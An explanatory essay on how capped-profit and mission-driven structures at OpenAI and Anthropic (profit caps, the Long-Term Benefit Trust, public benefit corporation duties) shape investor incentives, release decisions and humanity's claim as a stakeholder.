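# Capped-profit and mission-driven AI companies: humanity's claim as a stakeholder and the effect of corporate structure on release decisions

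## Why some AI companies limit profit and shareholder control

A few companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted corporate structures that limit what their investors can earn or decide. The best known are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both sell products, have raised very large sums from private investors, and have committed to benefiting humanity as a whole. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised the excess to a nonprofit that also controlled the company. Anthropic has never capped returns, but it has given an independent trust the power to choose most of its board of directors. The founders hoped these structures would leave the people in charge free to choose safety when it conflicted with profit, especially when deciding whether to release a new AI system.

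### How an ordinary company divides power

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so that state's law sets the usual pattern. Shareholders own the company, elect its directors and vote on some major transactions. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders, and courts generally defer to business decisions that directors make loyally and carefully. The State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes this deference, which lawyers call the business judgment rule.

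Directors therefore have wide freedom, but they answer only to shareholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its structure, says this is because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and because companies often pay directors in shares. The law also allows directors of conventional companies to weigh other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a commentary on a recent case by the law firm Cooley.

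Control of a startup usually passes from its founders, who begin with all of it, to investors, as the legal scholar Gad Weiss describes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Each venture capital firm that leads a large funding round tends to receive a board seat, often with vetoes over strategic decisions, and by the later rounds investors may hold a majority of the board. Investors also have less formal influence because they pay in stages. When a startup is running out of cash, an investor can attach conditions to the next payment. Weiss notes that one condition could be the early release of a product that is not yet safe.

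### Why founders worried about releases

Anthropic gave an economic reason for departing from this pattern. An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who never agreed to it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public. It expected AI's externalities to be extremely large, from national security risks to threats to humanity's survival, and thought law and social norms had not caught up.

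In 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, described the same worry to TIME in terms of releases. A company gains an economic advantage from each extra week its model is the best on the market, but each extra week of testing before launch gives its safety researchers more confidence. He said the two were "at least theoretically in tension" and that the founders did not want anyone to force them to launch a model they were unsure about.

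Anthropic said that public benefit and commercial success align in most of its day-to-day work, because revenue pays for the large models its safety researchers depend on. It designed its structure for extreme events, in which a company might put being first to market ahead of checking a model for catastrophic risks.

### From a nonprofit to the stock market

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in donor commitments, and said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In March 2019, it said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created OpenAI LP, a partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and the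 nonprofit would own anything above the cap. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a competition that made safety hard to prioritize.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. In the certificate Anthropic filed with Delaware in 2021, the stated benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this wording to "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

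Anthropic's founders also wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment documents in 2021 and spent two years revising it. In September 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its power was to grow in steps, from electing one of five directors to electing three. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, call it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

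OpenAI proposed in late 2024 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's full control over it. After months of public criticism, it revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in charge. The revised plan led to the recapitalization of October 28, 2025, which board chair Bret Taylor (2025) presented as a simplification in *Built to benefit everyone*. Ordinary shares in a PBC, OpenAI Group, replaced the capped returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation held 26% of the shares when the deal closed.

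Anthropic then listed on the stock market with its structure in place. It submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents to the US securities regulator in June, published a version in October, and began trading on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that by then the trust elected four of seven directors through a single special share, while another special share gave the seven founders jointly 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning to buyers that the setup could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

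### Limits on returns, control and legal duties

These arrangements use three tools: limiting returns, giving control to people without a financial interest, and changing directors' legal duties. A company can use any one of them without the others, as the two companies' histories show.

| | Limit on returns | Control by people without a financial interest | Changed legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
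| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Yes | Nonprofit's board, on which only a minority could hold a stake | Mission ahead of returns, under agreements that investors signed |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | No | Foundation's board appoints all directors; the Foundation itself owns shares | PBC duties |
| Anthropic since 2023 | No | Trust elects a number of directors that has grown to four of seven | PBC duties |

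Capping returns can reduce investors' incentive to rush a launch, because an investor who has already reached the cap earns nothing more from its shares. The cap does not determine who makes the release decision, though, and an investor may want a product early for other reasons, such as using it in its own business.

A company can give people without a financial interest control over a decision, or over who makes it. This is different from protecting the company against outside shareholders in general. Anthropic's founders can outvote public shareholders on general matters, but they have a large financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them, counting certain options, worth about $20 billion per founder at the offering price of $83. The trustees hold no shares for their own benefit. If the founders' votes protect a cautious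 decision, it is because of the founders' convictions, whereas the trust is supposed to work even if those convictions weaken.

Formal control has limits too, and Weiss illustrates them with a numerical example. Suppose the people who control a startup care only about the public good. Their product has a net value to society of V, and a safety feature would raise that value by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The startup's investor threatens to cut off funding unless the product comes out at once, without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is 0.

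- If V is −15, the threat changes nothing. The product would do harm even with the feature, so the controllers would never release it.
- If V is −5, they would have added the feature and released a product worth 5. Under the threat they let the company close instead, and society loses 5.
- If V is 5, they give in, because a product worth 5 is better than none. Society loses the 10 that the feature would have added.

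In the last case, people with perfect motives and full legal authority still release too early. The example assumes a startup with no other source of money, and Anthropic is no longer in that position. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. But it had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It can pay for these commitments only from future sales or new investment, so it may still face pressure to release products even if no investor threatens it.

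Changing directors' legal duties affects what they may lawfully consider, for example when selling the company. Directors of a conventional Delaware company who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders, a rule known as the Revlon duty. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports a Delaware ruling of July 29, 2026 that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because they must balance price against the other interests in their care. In principle, the board of an AI company organized as a PBC could therefore turn down the highest bidder in favor of one it thought more careful.

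It is less clear how much the PBC form affects releases. Israel described it to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". It makes it harder for shareholders to sue a board for being cautious, but the board is not required to be cautious. Weiss argues that directors of conventional companies already have most of this flexibility. They can spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely question them.

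### What would count as evidence

A release decision here means a choice to launch, delay, restrict or withhold a model, including the choice of which tests to require first. The definition is broad because companies have many options between launching and not launching. A company may offer a model to a few selected customers, switch off a dangerous capability, or launch on schedule after cutting testing short. A launch after shortened testing looks ordinary from outside, even though the important decision was to shorten the tests.

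Executives and staff make most such choices. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that the board would make the important ones. Trustees elect directors, who supervise the executives who decide on or recommend a launch, so the trust's influence on a launch is indirect and can fail at any of these steps.

A company's structure made a difference to a release decision if a body with authority over the decision knew of it in time to affect it, acted for reasons tied to the mission, and changed the outcome from the one an ordinary company would have reached. Directors who learn of a launch from the news have not shaped it, whatever their formal powers. If a board postpones a launch because the product keeps crashing or the company is short of computing power, it has acted as any board would.

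The hardest thing to establish is whether an ordinary company would have acted differently, because nobody can observe what the same firm would have done under a conventional board. The most useful evidence would be a record of cases where executives wanted to launch and a mission-bound body overruled them, or attached conditions that cost the company money it had no commercial reason to give up.

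A cautious release does not meet this standard by itself, because caution is often profitable. Weiss gives the example of a safety feature that costs less than the lawsuits, bad publicity and regulatory attention it prevents. A board that cared only about the share price would approve it. Caution can also come from the convictions of the people in charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. If he keeps that promise, models may well come out later, but the delay would be his decision. The company's structure exists partly for cases in which a chief executive decides otherwise.

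A fast release does not prove that a company's structure failed. The controllers in Weiss's example released early for the public's sake, and a mission-bound board might sincerely judge that a useful model does more good in people's hands than in the laboratory. It could also be wrong. Weiss separates conflicts of interest from competence. Disinterested directors reduce conflicts of interest, but they may lack competence because they know less about the technology than the founders do. An outside director who distrusts the founders' motives could block a safe model, in which case the structure would have changed a release decision without benefiting humanity.

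This test can easily miss the board's influence when executives don't propose a risky launch because they expect the board to object. Directors then don't have to act, and the minutes show no disagreement. Anthropic relies on something like this influence when it describes the trust as a way to give directors the right incentives rather than as a veto. A lack of recorded interventions is therefore weak evidence that a structure has no effect. This influence can still leave evidence, such as a memo, testimony, or a testing rule that executives adopted with the board in mind. Without such evidence, an outsider can't distinguish it from the ordinary caution of a company that wants to avoid lawsuits.

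## How OpenAI's profit cap worked and why it was removed

When OpenAI created its for-profit partnership in March 2019, it agreed in advance on a separate cap on returns with each investor. It let first-round investors earn up to 100 times their investment because of the risk they were taking, and expected to offer lower multiples later. Only directors with no stake in the partnership could vote on payouts.

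### The terms

Suppose an investor puts in an amount I at a multiple of k, and has a claim to a share s of the profits that OpenAI distributes. If those profits total X, the investor receives the smaller of the ordinary share and the cap:

payoff = min(sX, kI)

In the first round, returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. TechCrunch gave the same example on the day of the announcement and thought the multiple was high, since 10 or 20 might have met many of the same goals. OpenAI justified the cap by saying that if it succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Its charter describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans.

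Each party's payout also depended on the order of payment, which outsiders know mainly from press reports and court exhibits. According to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a profile by the investor-research site Sacra, the earliest investors and employees came first, up to their caps. Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion from 2019 to 2023, came next. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes its terms as 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that. Microsoft's share was also capped, and the nonprofit received whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps.

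Firmer figures came out in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported on a memo that Microsoft's board received in January 2023. The memo put Microsoft's "target redemption amount", in effect its cap, at $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. Weiss cites a press rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion carried a multiple of 20. If the rumor was right, the other $12 billion carried an average multiple of six, which fits OpenAI's plan to lower the multiple over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, had applied the first-round multiple of 100 to Microsoft's whole investment and calculated a ceiling of $1.3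 trillion, about 14 times the figure in the memo.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that on the 2023 terms OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before it reached the residual, the leftover profit reserved for the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had a small capped claim within the $275 billion. OpenAI had valued the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed at $60.8 million, and the claim was 100 times that, or $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of the total. Microsoft's claim was 15 times as large, and Schizer asked whether its contribution had really been that much more important.

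Press reports had suggested since 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The trial evidence supports this, at least for Microsoft. GeekWire reported that a footnote in the memo provided for the increase, and Luciano-Adams mentions an additional adjustment for inflation. Schizer described the increases as applying to investors generally. At 20% a year, a $92 billion cap would rise to $110 billion after one year and $191 billion after four.

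The increases were to continue until Microsoft had collected its target, like interest on an unpaid debt, and they came out of the nonprofit's residual. This gave the nonprofit a financial reason to want revenue early. A year's delay in paying Microsoft would at first have added $18 billion to the amount due before the nonprofit received its residual, whereas under a fixed cap that amount would not have grown.

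### What the cap did to an investor's incentives

Suppose the first-round investor has $10 million at stake and OpenAI has to choose between two ways of releasing a model. The figures are invented. A careful release would certainly return $400 million to the investor. A hasty release would have a 20% chance of winning the market and returning $3 billion, and would otherwise return $100 million.

| | Careful release | Hasty release | Average value of the hasty release |
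|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $400 million | $3 billion or $100 million | 0.2 × $3 billion + 0.8 × $100 million = $680 million |
| Cap of $1 billion | $400 million | $1 billion or $100 million | 0.2 × $1 billion + 0.8 × $100 million = $280 million |

The cap makes an investor who looks only at the average payout switch from preferring the hasty release to preferring the careful one.

The reversal depends on the size of the cap. At $1.6 billion, or 160 times the investment, the two releases are equally attractive, and at any higher cap the investor again prefers the hasty one. If this investor's cap rose by 20% a year, the third increase would take it to $1.73 billion and remove the incentive to be careful.

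The $2 billion that the investor cannot keep goes to the nonprofit, whose average gain from the hasty release is $400 million. The nonprofit gains nothing from the careful release, because the investor stays below the cap. A nonprofit board that looked only at its own income would therefore want the hasty release. The cap moved the incentive to gamble from the investor to the nonprofit, on the assumption that the nonprofit's directors would care more about the mission than about money. So the cap could do little as a safeguard unless the nonprofit controlled the company.

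The cap makes no difference when the sums are smaller. Suppose the careful release returns $20 million for certain, and the hasty one has an even chance of returning $60 million or $5 million. The hasty release returns $32.5 million on average, and the investor prefers it with or without a cap, since no outcome is near $1 billion. Launching a product a few months early will rarely decide whether an early investor makes a hundredfold return, so in such decisions a capped investor usually has the same incentives as any other.

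Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders. If the hasty release also did $5 billion of damage to people with no connection to OpenAI, every number above would stay the same. The cap makes the investor avoid large financial gambles, which protects the public only when the financial gamble is also the dangerous choice.

### When safety is the gamble

Weiss finds two purposes in OpenAI's statements about the cap. One was to ensure that most of the value OpenAI created would benefit everyone. The other was to encourage investors and employees to balance commerce with safety. The second purpose seems to assume that most people will give up some money to avoid harming others, but only up to a certain amount, and that a cap makes the profit at stake less likely to exceed that amount.

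Weiss doubts that this works reliably, partly because spending on safety can itself be a gamble. In an example from the same article, a startup called Alpha is worth $100 million and has two equal owners, Romeo, whose return is capped, and Juliette, whose return is not. The managers propose a safety feature that is good for society. It has an even chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average, the feature would add $5 million to Alpha's value and $2.5 million to Juliette's half, so she agrees, but whether Romeo agrees depends on his cap.

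- With a cap of $500 million, he gains $2.5 million on average, as Juliette does, and agrees.
- With a cap of $50 million, which is what his half is worth already, he gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. He loses $2.5 million on average and will refuse unless he cares enough about the public to accept the loss.
- With a cap of $5 million, he receives $5 million whatever happens. Money gives him no reason to refuse, and even a slight concern for other people is enough to make him agree.

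Lowering a cap therefore does not always improve an investor's incentives, which are worst when the cap is close to what the investor already expects to receive.

The example depends on Romeo having a veto over safety measures, which OpenAI's investors probably lacked. Court files reviewed by GeekWire include an internal memo from June 2019 on the approval rights that came with Microsoft's first $1 billion. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partners' money, which was enough to block "Major Decisions" such as changes of structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution. GeekWire's account does not mention product releases or safety measures among them. An investor who opposed a safety measure would have had to rely on informal pressure, though Microsoft's could have been considerable because it also supplied OpenAI's computing power.

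A more serious difficulty is that a cap limits only the return on an investor's shares, and there are other ways to profit from a company. Weiss points out that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. These investors often care more about getting early access to technology, or customers for their own products, than about the return on their shares. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial aims above strategic ones. Individuals can also benefit through their other investments. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, held interests, including the fusion startup Helion.

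Microsoft's correspondence supports Weiss on this point. In July 2019 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to GeekWire, she expected the main financial return, if OpenAI succeeded, to come from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, whose revenue did not count toward the cap. An early launch that filled Microsoft's data centers would therefore have benefited the company even if its stake in OpenAI paid nothing more.

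Payments under a separate revenue-sharing agreement are another such channel. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report, which it could not verify, that the companies had limited these payments to a total of $38 billion. This ceiling is easily confused with the profit cap, but it applies to a share of OpenAI's sales and does not limit what Microsoft can earn on its equity in OpenAI.

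Weiss still sees some use for caps. When profit and the public interest conflict, a cap low enough to affect expected payouts always brings the investor's interest somewhat closer to the public's. But the people negotiating a cap cannot know in advance whether the next important decision will involve such a conflict or be more like the one Romeo faced.

### Amoral drift

The cap lasted six years. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one possible reason such commitments weaken. They called it "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments even when their shareholders would like to keep them.

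Their argument starts with a "clean" company whose shareholders would accept lower profits to keep it clean. A bidder offers to buy their shares at a premium, planning to raise profits by making the company "dirty". Each shareholder feels responsible for the damage only as far as her own decision affects the result. If she owns a few hundred shares out of many millions, her decision has almost no effect, but she collects the whole premium on her shares by selling. Everyone reasons the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors can foresee this, so they adopt the dirty policy themselves to keep control. Many of them also believe that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so the company may become dirty even without a bidder.

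Hart and Zingales suggested several defenses, including commitments in a company's charter, shares with extra votes, and a self-perpetuating board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had a board of this kind. Shareholders could not elect its directors, and a bidder could not buy control of the company without the nonprofit's consent.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had guarded against the wrong people. Both needed scarce engineers and huge amounts of computing power but could not afford to pay entirely in cash, so they gave employees and technology companies a stake in future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its servers. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company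 at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter's main evidence is the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

This theory warrants caution. The chapter presents its account of the 2023 crisis as speculation, and asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe development. If they weren't, the company didn't drift from that commitment. The theory also doesn't specify when drift should happen, so a company that has kept its mission for ten years isn't evidence against it. Finally, the chapter describes the threat from traditional shareholders as "virtually nonexistent" at these companies, which fits badly with the end of the profit cap. Employees and Microsoft had an interest in that change, but much of the pressure came from new investors who wanted ordinary shares.

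One of the chapter's proposed remedies is to tie employees' pay to safety, but whoever measured safety would then control the pay, and shares typically vest within about three years, while some harms might take decades to appear. Another is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission, so existing owners would lose part of the company if they pushed it toward profit. The difficulty is finding enough people willing to lend on such terms, and OpenAI was about to accept money on nearly the opposite terms.

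### How the cap ended

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if it failed to restructure within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* adds that the investors wanted to own shares in a conventional company with no cap on profits. In 2025, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank made a large investment that was also partly conditional on the restructuring. By May of that year, investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI missed its deadlines, according to *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* in Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism.

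In December 2024, OpenAI argued publicly for the change on financial grounds, saying that it had to raise more capital than it had imagined and that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity". It also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance.

Zingales, who had become a critic of the restructuring, disagreed. He argued, in a passage quoted by Obsolete, that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really limit a company's ability to raise funds, so the purpose of the change must be to escape the duty to humanity. He was probably right about a multiple of 100, but later investors had lower caps, and an investor who can make at most six or seven times the stake has much more reason to object. The conditions attached to the 2024 investment are also direct evidence that investors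 minded the existing terms. They don't show that the investors would have withdrawn if OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI had raised $13 billion from Microsoft with caps in place.

Altman gave a different explanation in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but went ahead with removing the caps. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but that with many good AGI companies, a normal structure in which everyone had stock was simpler. He seems to have reasoned that competition would keep any one company from earning the enormous profits the cap was meant to redirect.

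Obsolete replied that if OpenAI was no longer likely to earn such profits, the caps would never apply, and investors would have no reason to want them gone. This is a good objection, but a cap can bother investors who do not expect to reach it, for example by making their stake harder to value or resell. Altman's point helps explain why the nonprofit might have accepted less for its residual, but not why investors insisted on removing the caps.

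Microsoft's cap, at least, seems to have come within reach. Its target under the 2023 terms was $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one yearly increase. Fortune reported that the ordinary shares Microsoft received in October 2025 were worth around $135 billion. On paper, its stake was already worth more than the old terms would have let it collect, even without AGI. The comparison is rough because the new agreement also changed other terms. For instance, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

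OpenAI removed the cap by replacing profit-sharing units, which entitled investors and employees to distributions up to a limit, with conventional stock. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati described this plan in The Information in May 2025 and said OpenAI believed the exchange would satisfy its commitments to two investors, SoftBank and Thrive Capital. Microsoft had to consent because its approval rights from 2019 covered changes of structure. In practice, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also had to consent, and they dropped their objections in return for conditions on safety. After the recapitalization, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI Group, slightly more than the foundation, and all holders had the same type of stock. GeekWire confirms that Microsoft's caps were removed entirely.

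### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit had exchanged its right to all returns above the caps for about a quarter of the company. Taylor valued the new stake at about $130 billion and argued that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it would have been paid only after OpenAI had paid hundreds of billions of dollars to others.

Critics thought the restructuring was a terrible bargain, and Obsolete collected several of their arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the greatest theft in human history. He estimated that control of the company alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the shares, before any payment for the lost profits. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits ever from the public's point of view. Obsolete itself used work by Anton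 Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who has estimated that AGI would be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. On Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit, and Microsoft would have received less than 1%. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

According to figures from the Musk trial, parties other than the nonprofit had claims of about $269 billion on the 2023 terms, before any yearly increase. If OpenAI had paid out more than $275 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received everything except that $269 billion.

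| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | At most $6 billion | $52 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares are better than the old claim only below about $363 billion. If other parties' claims had grown by 20% a year for four years, with nothing paid in the meantime, the break-even point would have risen to about $750 billion.

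Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026, which favors the critics if only the trial figures are counted, but those figures leave out everyone who invested after 2023. Those investors put in roughly $48 billion in the 2024 round and through SoftBank. If they had accepted Microsoft's average multiple of seven, their claims would have added more than $330 billion. With two yearly increases on the older claims, the nonprofit would then have received about $130 billion at that valuation, less than the nearly $200 billion that its shares were worth according to trial testimony. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what caps, if any, the new investors would have accepted.

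So it is hard to say whether the nonprofit lost or gained at around the company's present value. Most of the critics' case depends on outcomes worth several trillion dollars, in which no plausible set of caps would have left investors with three-quarters of the money. Even a small chance of such an outcome would have made the residual valuable. In 2019, OpenAI gave the possibility of these outcomes as its reason for having a cap.

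Taylor's point about timing still has some force. At the start of 2025, the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand. At the end of the year, it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the foundation wants to prepare society for AGI, money that arrives afterward may come too late. OpenAI used to warn that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. But the foundation has to sell its shares or borrow against them before it can spend what they are worth.

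The price of control is harder to settle because the foundation still chooses OpenAI Group's directors. Mowshowitz's 20–40% would be a fair price for giving up all control, which OpenAI proposed in 2024. The foundation gave up only some control in the final deal, so the right figure is presumably lower, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

The exchange also changed what each party gains from a risky release. Without the cap, the investor in the earlier example again values the hasty release at $680 million and prefers it to the careful one. The foundation gained only from extreme success under the cap, but it now shares in ordinary profits and loses money when the company's value falls. It also kept a smaller version of its old claim, since it receives additional shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. The Information's source expected those shares to be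 worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion.

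## What it means to call humanity a stakeholder

The OpenAI Foundation now holds the same type of shares as Microsoft but is supposed to hold them for everyone's benefit. OpenAI stated this idea most strongly in its 2018 charter, a public list of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does for a child who will inherit an estate. OpenAI then promised to minimize conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. The stakeholders here seem to be people with money or careers at risk in the company, and humanity is the party OpenAI promised to protect from their conflicts of interest.

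Anthropic's promise is weaker but appears in a more binding document, its certificate of incorporation, which commits the company "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that aim against shareholders' returns. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes both companies alongside Google DeepMind, which also says it builds AI "to benefit humanity" although its parent is a conventional corporation. Readers can therefore learn little from the wording alone about who controls a company or what duties its directors owe.

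Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty as broad as the one in OpenAI's charter can be binding. He compares it with the duty in Meinhard v. Salmon, a classic New York case in which a man secretly took a valuable lease that had come to him through a joint venture. The court ruled that he should have told his partner and let him share in it. The victim, the opportunity and the remedy were easy to identify. With humanity as the other partner, it is unclear what OpenAI would have to disclose or share, or who would receive it.

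### Four different claims

People who call humanity a stakeholder may mean that it is the beneficiary of a charity. A charity has no owners and must use its property for its stated purpose. Latsonas imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a local library. She may deduct her costs, but the rest belongs to the cause. The library's readers benefit, though they can't choose her route and generally can't sue her if she wastes the money. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders chose this form because they thought a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission.

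A second possibility is that directors must weigh humanity's interests in their decisions, which is roughly what the law requires of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC). This gives humanity a modest claim, since directors can consider its interests carefully and still decide against them.

Humanity can also receive surplus profit, as it was meant to under the profit cap. The Foundation's shares now serve a similar purpose. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly $20 for each person alive.

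The most demanding claim is that people are entitled to a say, through a vote, a representative, or at least a chance to object before the company acts. Altman (2026) came closest to endorsing it in *Our principles*, where he wrote that democratic processes, rather than AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He did not specify which decisions or processes, and the essay repeats OpenAI's mission without mentioning a fiduciary duty.

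A company can satisfy one of these claims while ignoring the others. If OpenAI rushed out a very profitable model against the wishes of most people, it could increase the surplus for charity and still deny the public any say.

### The moral argument

Neither company has set out a full argument for treating humanity this way, but their statements suggest one:

1. People whom others expose to a serious risk without their consent have a claim on those who impose it.
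2. Advanced AI exposes everyone to a serious risk, and almost nobody has consented.
3. Everyone therefore has a claim on the companies that develop advanced AI.
4. A company can honor that claim through its corporate structure.

Imposing a risk on people plausibly gives them a claim, but that claim can't be a veto. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because it brings them ambulances and groceries. On this view, people exposed to AI have a claim to reasonable care and a share of the benefits.

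This gives a moral reason for sharing surplus profit. A commission that OpenAI convened in 2025 to advise on its philanthropy expressed a similar concern when it dedicated its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), partly to people who face AI's perils "without guarantee of ownership in its promises". But sharing benefits can justify only some risks. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with AI's help gains nothing from a later grant to a hospital. For risks of that kind, humanity's claim has to be mainly a claim to prevention.

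The premise that advanced AI endangers everyone is partly a factual claim, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to make this risk acceptable. Altman's essay mentions models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily dismiss such warnings as exaggerated, as a skeptic might, because they justified their unusual structures by saying the danger was real.

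Many other harms fall on particular groups. People who lose their jobs to AI, or pay higher electricity bills because of a nearby data center, have stronger claims as workers and neighbors than as members of humanity. Using AI isn't consent either, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has not agreed to let a stranger use the same model to plan an attack.

If both premises are true, everyone has a claim on every developer, whatever its structure. Google would owe the public as much care as OpenAI does. The claim would exist whether or not a company's charter mentioned it.

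The last premise is the hardest to defend, because it depends on how institutions work as well as on what people owe each other. Removing directors' financial interests may improve their motives, but they still have to work out what the public's claim requires in a particular case. They also control only one company, so if a competitor will release a similar model next month, a cautious board may delay the public's exposure by only a few weeks.

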